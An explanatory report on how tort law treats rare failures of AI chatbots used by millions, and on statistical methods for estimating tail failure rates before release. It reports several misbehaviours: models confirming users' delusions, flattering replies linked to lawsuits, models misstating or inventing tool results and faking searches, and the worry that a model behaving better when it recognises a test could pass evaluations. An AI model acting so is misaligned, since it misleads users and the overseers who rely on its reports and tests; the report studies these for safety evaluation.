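# Foreseeability and acceptable failure rates for AI systems used by millions of people

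## Why does a very small failure rate become a legal question?

An AI model that fails in one conversation out of a million will fail a thousand times a day if it has a billion conversations a day. A failure is an output that departs from what the developer intends and could contribute to harm, such as a wrong drug dose or encouragement of a user's suicidal thoughts. Most failures injure nobody, because the user spots the mistake, ignores the advice or was only curious. But some will injure people, and courts, regulators and developers then have to decide who pays, whether the developer should have prevented the injury, and how low a failure rate must be before a company may release a model.

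The one-in-a-million rate is illustrative, but the volume is realistic. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 2.5 billion messages a day on its chatbot, ChatGPT. A year later, the company had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

At a failure rate of about one in a million, any single conversation is very safe. Someone who held ten conversations a day would wait about 270 years, on average, for a failure. Across all users' conversations, though, the developer can be nearly sure that failures will happen today and that one will eventually hurt somebody, but cannot predict who or when. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, explains why this strains legal doctrine. The law usually limits liability to injuries that the defendant could foresee, and a developer cannot predict which falsehood a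 model will produce in response to a new input. The paper takes seriously the legal scholar Lior's reply that failures are foreseeable as a class even if no single one is, but adds that this leaves open how to divide the fault among developer, user and others.

Other products raise the same issue as AI. People climb ladders every day without trouble, yet VCU Libraries' *Product Liability* gives a yearly toll of 300 deaths and 130,000 injuries needing emergency treatment. Those figures come from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission and are now well over a decade old. Ladder makers know that some of their customers will fall, and they lawfully sell ladders anyway.

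### Negligence

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which the law provides a remedy, usually money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, so the details differ by state. Tort law is meant to compensate people for wrongful injuries, deter careless conduct and sometimes punish it.

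Negligence is the most common tort, and a claim for it has four elements: duty, breach, damage and causation. A driver who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian has breached the duty of reasonable care that every motorist owes to pedestrians. The pedestrian has suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate, which mostly means bodily harm or damage to property (courts are much warier of claims for lost revenue alone). To prove causation, the pedestrian has to show both that the collision would not have happened without the driver's inattention (but-for cause) and that the connection was direct enough to justify liability (proximate cause). Foreseeability is usually considered as part of proximate cause, since defendants typically are liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.

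In negligence law, risky conduct that injures no one gives nobody a claim. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) compares it to running a red light. A driver who hits no one may get a traffic ticket but has not committed negligence. So if a model fails a thousand times a day and injures one person a week, only one person a week has a potential tort claim, and the other failures matter in court only as evidence.

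Breach concerns what people did, so a harmful output does not prove that anyone was careless. The plaintiff must show carelessness in how the developer designed, tested, released or maintained the model. The standard is reasonable care, judged objectively by the precautions a reasonable person would take in the same position. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), courts weigh the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of the safeguards, a comparison that the Hand formula expresses algebraically. Choi notes that a developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, or defend itself by citing industry practice if the whole industry took too few precautions, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use.

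### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable however careful it was. The most relevant example is product liability, where the injured person must prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective at the time of sale and that the defect caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service explains that one argument for not requiring proof of carelessness is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, better than a consumer can.

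Liability then depends on what counts as a defect. US courts mostly follow the definitions in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints them. The Restatement defines three kinds of defect, and a ladder can have any of them.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a missing rivet in one ladder. If a rung gives way as a result, the maker is liable even if its quality control was the best in the world, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Does the Law Provide Useful Guidance?*

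A product has a design defect if its intended design poses a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, and leaving out the alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Suppose every ladder of a certain model has smooth metal feet that slide on tiles, and rubber feet would have cost very little. No ladder of that model is worse than any other, and Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) stress in *Product Liability and Safety* that if a design is defective, so is every product made to it.

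The remaining kind is failure to warn, where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For example, an aluminium ladder conducts electricity but is sold without a warning to keep it away from power lines.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. To decide whether an alternative design or a warning was "reasonable", a court weighs much the same things as in a negligence case, and Choi observes that reasonableness now governs most of product liability law. Strict liability for design still differs from negligence, however. According to a summary by the legal publisher Justia, the Maryland Supreme Court held in May 2026 that a plaintiff need not prove a duty of care for a strict-liability design claim, though duty remains an element of negligence and failure-to-warn claims.

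The kind of defect a plaintiff alleges can decide the case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas jury had awarded $215,380 to a man who said that the rear axle of his nearly new truck came loose and made him crash. Ford argued that the crash had torn the axle loose. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked the jurors only whether the truck was unreasonably dangerous, and not whether it deviated from Ford's specifications. Without a finding of deviation, according to the opinion in CALI, the jury might have been faulting the truck's design, and Texas law requires proof of a safer alternative for a design claim. The court also said that a product failure alone does not generally prove a defect.

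A chatbot's rare failure does not fit neatly into these categories. It resembles the missing rivet because the developer did not intend it, but it also resembles the slippery feet because every user talks to the same model and runs the same small risk of a bad answer. If a court treated the failure like the missing rivet, the developer would be liable however careful it had been. If the court treated it like the slippery feet, the plaintiff would have to show what a better model would have looked like.

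Some jurisdictions have also not settled whether a chatbot is a "product". Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, reported that the few US courts to consider whether software is a product had mostly decided it was not, unless it came inside a physical product. Since then, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide, has treated a chatbot app as a product for design claims, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes.

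### Foreseeable, reasonable, acceptable

Foreseeability, reasonable care, safety and liability are separate questions. Knowing that a failure would happen does not by itself make a company liable, and doing all it reasonably could to prevent the failure does not by itself make the product safe enough.

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. Choi writes that it is enough if the general nature of the harm should have been foreseen, so the exact course of events need not be predictable. But Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and say that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

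Whether a defendant took reasonable care depends on what it did about the harm it could foresee. A ladder maker can foresee that some customers will fall. If it fits rubber feet, tests the rungs and prints a sensible label, it has probably not been negligent towards a customer who falls anyway.

Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable means considering the product as a whole, after all those precautions. A maker may have taken every reasonable precaution and still have a product too dangerous to sell. A company can also be negligent for skipping a cheap precaution, even if most people tolerate the product's overall risk.

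After an injury, a judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty and whether the claim can go to trial. A jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant took reasonable care and whether the injury was foreseeable enough. Both consider one plaintiff and know that the harm occurred. Before any injury, legislatures and regulators are responsible for deciding how much risk a product may carry, and where they have set no figure, the developer has to choose one. A figure fixed in advance is called a risk acceptance criterion. Official guidance does not always supply one. Choi points out that the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment".

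Breaking a safety rule is strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, but obeying one is usually much weaker evidence that a company took enough care. Courts typically treat compliance with regulations as "necessary, but not sufficient", as van der Merwe and colleagues put it. A jury could therefore find a developer negligent even though its model stayed within the failure rate a regulator allowed, unless a statute said otherwise.

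### Per message, per conversation or per user

A failure rate is the share of messages, conversations or users in which a failure occurs, so it means little without its unit. Suppose a model fails in one message out of a million, independently and with the same probability for each message. The chance of at least one failure in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the rate per message. When this chance is small, it is very nearly *n* times *p*. The same model therefore fails in about one in 50,000 conversations in which the user sends 20 messages, and someone who sends 5,000 messages in a year has about a one in 200 chance of encountering a failure that year.

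OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the people active in a given week. Among a billion weekly users, 0.07% would be 700,000 people. For signs of heightened emotional attachment, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. These percentages measure the state of users, not failures of the model, but they show where a failure would be most dangerous. OpenAI also warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in how they are measured can change the results a great deal.

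The simple conversion breaks down because messages are not independent. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade as a conversation grows, so a rate measured on short exchanges will understate the danger of long ones. OpenAI also wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be spread across many messages that each look ordinary. People send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so the risk to each user can rise even if the failure rate per message stays the same.

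The failure rate per user over a stated period is usually the most informative for legal purposes, because the claimant is a person. The rate per message looks smallest.

### Why no test can show a rate of zero

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, giving more likely tokens a better chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains how a setting called temperature controls this choice. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, and above zero it sometimes picks another. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers, and one of those answers may be a failure.

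Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation in practice. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because of the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and the software changes that order according to how many requests it is handling together. One user's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. He also wrote a fix that made all 1,000 answers identical, but it raised the running time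 from 26 seconds to 42 in a speed test on a smaller model.

Models also vary in whether they refuse harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, giving each model every request 20 times with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance for 18% to 28% of the requests. For one model, a single run matched the overall verdict only 92.5% of the time. This is good evidence that passing a safety test once proves little. It is weak evidence of how often large commercial models fail, because the models tested were small, the grading software added some noise, and the worst instability came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Verdicts on self-harm requests hardly varied, but there were only 15 of those requests.

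If a model's true failure rate is one in a million conversations, a developer who tests 10,000 representative conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, so the test can't reliably distinguish this model from one that never fails. Making the outputs perfectly repeatable would help engineers reproduce a fault once they had found it, but testing would still miss faults because users keep typing things that no tester has tried.

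## How does a failure probability become an expected number of injured people?

The average number of failures is the number of conversations, *n*, times the probability of a failure in each one, *p*. A model that has a million conversations a day and fails in one out of a million will fail once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 63%, so more than a third of days pass without a failure, while others have two or three. This chance is easy to confuse with the average, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the two in a footnote on exactly this case.

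When *n* is large, *p* is small and failures are independent, the daily number of failures closely follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events. If the average is λ = *np*, the probability of exactly *k* failures is e^(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!, and the probability of none is e^(−λ). The count typically differs from the average by about √λ. At a billion conversations a day, λ is 1,000 and √λ is about 32, so nearly every day would have between 900 and 1,100 failures.

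Angell and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition on real models by giving five open models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

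A system can fail often without injuring many people. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents at Meta misbehaved in about 29% of 42,920 real sessions, for example by ignoring instructions or getting stuck in loops. These failures usually wasted some of an engineer's time.

### The chain from use to injury

Getting from use to injuries takes four numbers:

expected injuries = users × share of users at risk × failure rate among them × injuries caused per failure

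For suicide, the users are everyone who talks to the chatbot in a given week, and the share at risk is the fraction who show signs of planning suicide. The failure rate is the fraction of those people who get a failing reply, such as encouragement or information about methods. The injuries caused per failure include only those that a proper reply would have avoided.

That last factor is the chance of injury after a bad reply minus the chance after a good one. People who are planning suicide are in danger whatever a chatbot tells them, so counting everyone who was harmed after a bad reply would overestimate the injuries it caused. Comparing the bad reply with no chatbot at all would give a different number. A chatbot that persuades many people to call a crisis line might prevent more injuries than its failures cause, though that wouldn't help the people its failures injured.

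### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users were at risk, along with evidence that a recent update to GPT-5, its default model, had made the replies safer.

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in non-compliant replies in real use | Score on hard test cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
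| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% → 97% |

For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. One person can show several kinds of sign, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people a week.

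OpenAI reported how far the failure rate had fallen but not the rate itself. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If the rate is per user, 1.2 million people would have 42,000 bad outcomes a week in the first case and 420 in the second.

The 91% test score cannot supply the missing failure rate, because OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, to leave room to measure improvement, and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help "9% of the time". Applying that rate to 1.2 million people would give 108,000 failures a week, but only by treating the test conversations as typical.

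A model's failure rate can be much higher on hard prompts than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a 5.2% failure rate on hard prompts about sexual content. OpenAI also simulated deployment by having the new model write the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. In that simulation, the failure rate for sexual content was 0.07%, about 75 times lower. GPT-5.6 did slightly better than its predecessor on the hard prompts, but its predicted failure rate in ordinary traffic was 40% higher.

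The same simulation predicted disallowed mental-health responses in 0.02% of conversation turns, down from 0.03% for the previous model. At that rate, the 2.5 billion messages a day that OpenAI reported in 2025 would produce 500,000 such responses a day. This rate can't be used directly as the missing failure rate in the chain, because it is a share of all turns, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. It already reflects how few users are at risk, so multiplying it by the share at risk would count that twice. It also describes the model's output without OpenAI's other safeguards.

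The 0.02% figure is also puzzling because it is twice the share of messages in which OpenAI had seen possible signs of psychosis or mania the year before. Either the newer category is much broader, or the automatic grader flags many harmless replies. OpenAI cautions that the grader's labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published between those two reports, reported more than 900 million weekly users. It announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gave no new estimate of how many users were at risk.

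### Why rare events are hard to count

Even the 0.15% is uncertain, because finding a rare kind of conversation among billions requires an automatic detector, and detectors make mistakes. Engineers measure these mistakes using precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags.

Suppose that 500 messages out of a million contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.05%. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other messages, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the flagged messages contain those signs. Counting every flagged message would overestimate the true number almost threefold. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger, and OpenAI says it has to accept some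 false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

Human experts also disagree about doubtful cases. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether particular responses in serious cases were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. This disagreement affects the failure rate more than the share at risk, because a developer can substantially change its reported failure rate by choosing a stricter or more lenient standard.

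### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked for a different kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment", which means that a conversation leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from none to severe. Over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's.

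The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), was potential "reality distortion", for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. Anthropic gives rates of one in 2,100 for users who systematically handed moral judgments to Claude and one in 6,000 for users who let it make many of their decisions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

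The study also goes one step further than OpenAI's figures by looking for signs that the conversation had affected the user. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day.

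Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot. But the rates could also overstate how often Claude caused these outcomes. Some of those users would have held the same beliefs or ended the same relationships anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. The consequences that Anthropic lists include lost money, damaged relationships and effects on health. A court is unlikely to compensate someone for a regretted text message, so even the 0.018% rate is a poor guide to how many people would have a tort claim.

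### An example with 1.2 billion users

Nobody has published all four numbers for any chatbot, so a complete calculation needs some invented ones. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly as many as ChatGPT, and OpenAI's 0.15% still applies, then 1.8 million people show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

If 1% of them receive a failing reply in a given week, that is 18,000 people. If one failure in 10,000 causes an injury that would not otherwise have happened, the expected number of injuries is 1.8 a week, or about 94 a year. Both rates are invented for this example. Under them, each person in the group would have a one-in-a-million chance per week of being injured by a failure.

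Because the factors are multiplied together, making any one of them ten times larger raises the estimate to 936 injuries a year, and making it ten times smaller lowers it to about nine. Some factors could plausibly be further off than others. The true number of users can't be ten times higher, for example, because 12 billion is more than the world's population. The next table varies one factor at a time, within a rough margin of error chosen for illustration.

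| Factor | Value | Where it comes from | Possible error | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | Roughly ChatGPT's size | 10% either way | 84 to 103 |
| Share at risk | 0.15% | OpenAI's 2025 estimate | Threefold | 31 to 281 |
| Failure rate among them | 1% | Invented | Tenfold | 9 to 936 |
| Injuries caused per failure | 1 in 10,000 | Invented | A hundredfold | 1 to 9,360 |

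The number of injuries per failure is the biggest unknown. A developer can estimate the failure rate by sampling conversations and grading the replies, but it usually can't tell from chat logs what happened to the user afterwards. Finding out would mean linking conversations to hospital and death records, which raises privacy problems.

Even perfect records might not show whether the failures caused harm. Suppose that one in 1,000 people in the at-risk group would be injured in any given week whatever the chatbot did (another invented figure). Among the 18,000 who received a bad reply, 18 would be injured anyway, and the failures would add 1.8. Chance moves a weekly count of 18 up or down by about four, which would hide the effect. Over a year there would be about 936 background injuries and 94 extra ones, with chance variation of about 31, so the increase would probably be detectable. But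 any one injury would be about ten times more likely to have happened anyway than to have been caused by a failure, which would be a serious problem for a family trying to prove its case.

The yearly comparison also assumes that people who got bad replies were otherwise in the same state as people who got good ones, which is probably false.

### Failures cluster in vulnerable users and long conversations

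Multiplying these factors gives the right average only if each one is measured among the people selected by the factors before it. The injury rate per failure must come from people who experience failures, not from at-risk users in general. If the most fragile users also receive the most bad replies, multiplying the general averages underestimates the number of injuries.

The effect can be large. For example, a very vulnerable tenth of the 1.8 million people might have a failure rate of 5.5% and suffer 5.5 injuries per 10,000 failures, while the others have a failure rate of 0.5% and suffer 0.5 injuries per 10,000 failures. Averaged over all 1.8 million people, these rates are still 1% and one in 10,000, but the expected total rises from 94 injuries a year to about 304, and the vulnerable tenth suffers 93% of those injuries.

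These numbers are also invented, but there is good evidence of clustering. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, against less than 1% in software development. The rate rose steadily with the user's vulnerability, and so did the share of those conversations in which disempowerment appeared to have occurred. This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because the same model graded both the user's state and Claude's replies.

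OpenAI's figures also suggest that risky messages cluster among the same users. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be about 1.75 million a week. The 0.07% of weekly users with such signs would be 560,000 people, each sending about three of those messages on average. If the messages were spread randomly across all users, they would come from almost 1.75 million people. One troubled user may therefore give the model several chances to fail, so a count of failures will overstate the number of people exposed to them and understate the danger to each person.

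Long conversations make this worse. In most of the patterns of reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues identified, the user's claims grew more elaborate as the conversation went on, and Claude kept confirming them. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. Signs of risk can also be spread across many messages, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on self-harm and violence in which only the broader conversation reveals the user's intent.

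Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even if the average rate is one in a million, some users may therefore face a risk of one in a thousand because of how they phrase their requests.

User complaints are an unreliable way to find these groups. In the Claude study, users gave potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-up ratings than usual. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

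### One flawed update fails for everyone

A thousand doctors make mostly different mistakes, which roughly average out over a year. A chatbot's users all talk to the same few models, so a change in a model changes the risk for all of them at once. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI's update raised GPT-5's score on the hard mental-health test from 27% to 92%, but an update that made the model worse would spread just as fast.

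OpenAI's GPT-4o model may be an example. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), the company retired it after eight lawsuits alleged that its overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. A court would still have to decide whether the model caused any of these injuries. But the lawsuits concern a general tendency of the model, and every user who confided in it was exposed to that tendency.

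In the example with 1.2 billion users, independent failures would produce about 94 injuries in a typical year, give or take ten. Suppose a flawed update raises the failure rate from 1% to 10% for four weeks before anyone notices. This would add about 65 injuries and bring the year's total to 158, which would be practically impossible under the Poisson formula.

The average, *np*, is the same whether or not failures are independent, so it is a poor guide to how bad a year can get. Suppose one chatbot injures about 94 people every year, while another injures nobody unless it receives a disastrous update, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would injure 9,400 people. Both have an expected harm of about 94 injuries a year, but the second would probably injure nobody for decades.

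## Can a developer know its tail rate before release?

A flawed update does the least damage if the developer finds the flaw before release. Ordinary testing is good at finding common failures. A tail rate is a failure rate so low that ordinary testing is unlikely to show a single case, but even a rate this low matters with a billion users. A developer can try to infer it from a test without failures, or use statistical methods to learn more from each trial.

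### The rule of three

By the rule of three, if a developer tests a model on *n* independent conversations and sees no failures, 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a rate above 3/*n* would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

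According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. ChatGPT's users send three million messages in under two minutes, but before release the developer has to generate and grade that many replies itself.

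The bound can be far above the true rate. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it can make a side effect look more common than it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Even a model that fails only once in ten million conversations has a 26% chance of failing at least once in a test of three million. Its developer would then need more trials to show that the rate is below one in a million.

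Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied these statistics to AdvBench, a public set of 520 test prompts. If a model produces no failures on all 520, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 0.57%. Kaur also calculated how much a clean run should change an earlier estimate of that rate. If rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 seem equally likely beforehand, a clean run lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the probability of the worse rate falls to about 7%. A test of this size therefore provides useful information about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

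The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sending 30,000 prompts 100 times each produces three million replies but tests only 30,000 of the prompts users might type. A grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound. The same arithmetic applies to test miles for self-driving cars. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

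### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely each query is to get a harmful reply. Two queries may both get a safe reply, even though one would get a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. It uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of queries.

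The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test query and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They take the ten highest scores and compare each with the share of queries that score higher, *S*(ψ). For many distributions, the extreme scores lie close to a straight line:

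log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the ten points as closely as possible, then extend the line. Its value at a share of one in 100,000 is their forecast for the riskiest query out of 100,000.

The straight line means that, when *p* is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the riskiest query by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should be about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last query would produce a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts, even though a developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen none. But the forecast is sensitive to errors. If the exponent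 for the riskiest query in 1,000 were really 4.5, the forecast would be about once in 340 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that at least one reply in a larger batch would be harmful, and those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

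These experiments extended a test by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would take more than six. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when users start asking for different things.

### Importance sampling

These forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure. If a harmful reply appears once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs tens of thousands of attempts to estimate its probability well. Angell and colleagues reduce the work by using importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration by giving each reply a weight:

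estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of replies, *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the real model would write reply *x*ᵢ, and *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the altered copy would. The last factor, *h*(*x*ᵢ), is 1 if a grader judges the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, as long as the altered copy can produce every reply the real model can.

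Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. They could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures.

The experiment with 10,000 repeats shows why such low probabilities matter. The share of harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose for all five models. For Phi-4 it went from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more of them after about 1,000 repeats. A developer that compares models on one reply per request may therefore choose the riskier one.

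Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure for a particular request. To turn this into a failure rate, the developer must also know how often users make that request and how they word it. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of failure from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower estimate is too small to check by ordinary sampling. In their main comparison with ordinary sampling, Angell and colleagues left out requests that had produced nothing harmful in 10,000 replies, so the accuracy of the smallest estimates is uncertain. They also tested only fairly small open models in single exchanges, and the method requires access to the model's weights, the internal values set during training.

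### Deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, the method OpenAI used for its GPT-5.6 forecasts. It starts from real traffic, so the developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask. The new model writes the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations, each cut off after one of the user's messages. An automated audit looks for new kinds of failure, and automatic graders count how often each known kind occurs. The developer uses these counts as its forecast, then checks it after release by running the same graders on real traffic.

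Models also seem less likely to recognise a simulated deployment as a test than a conventional test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to identify tests, labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of conventional tests as tests. This matters because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass millions of trials and still be unsafe.

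Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of failure. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard test prompts. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts gave no prediction.

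Predicting the size of a change was harder. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
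| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in false statements about tools. But it underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, 21-fold. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

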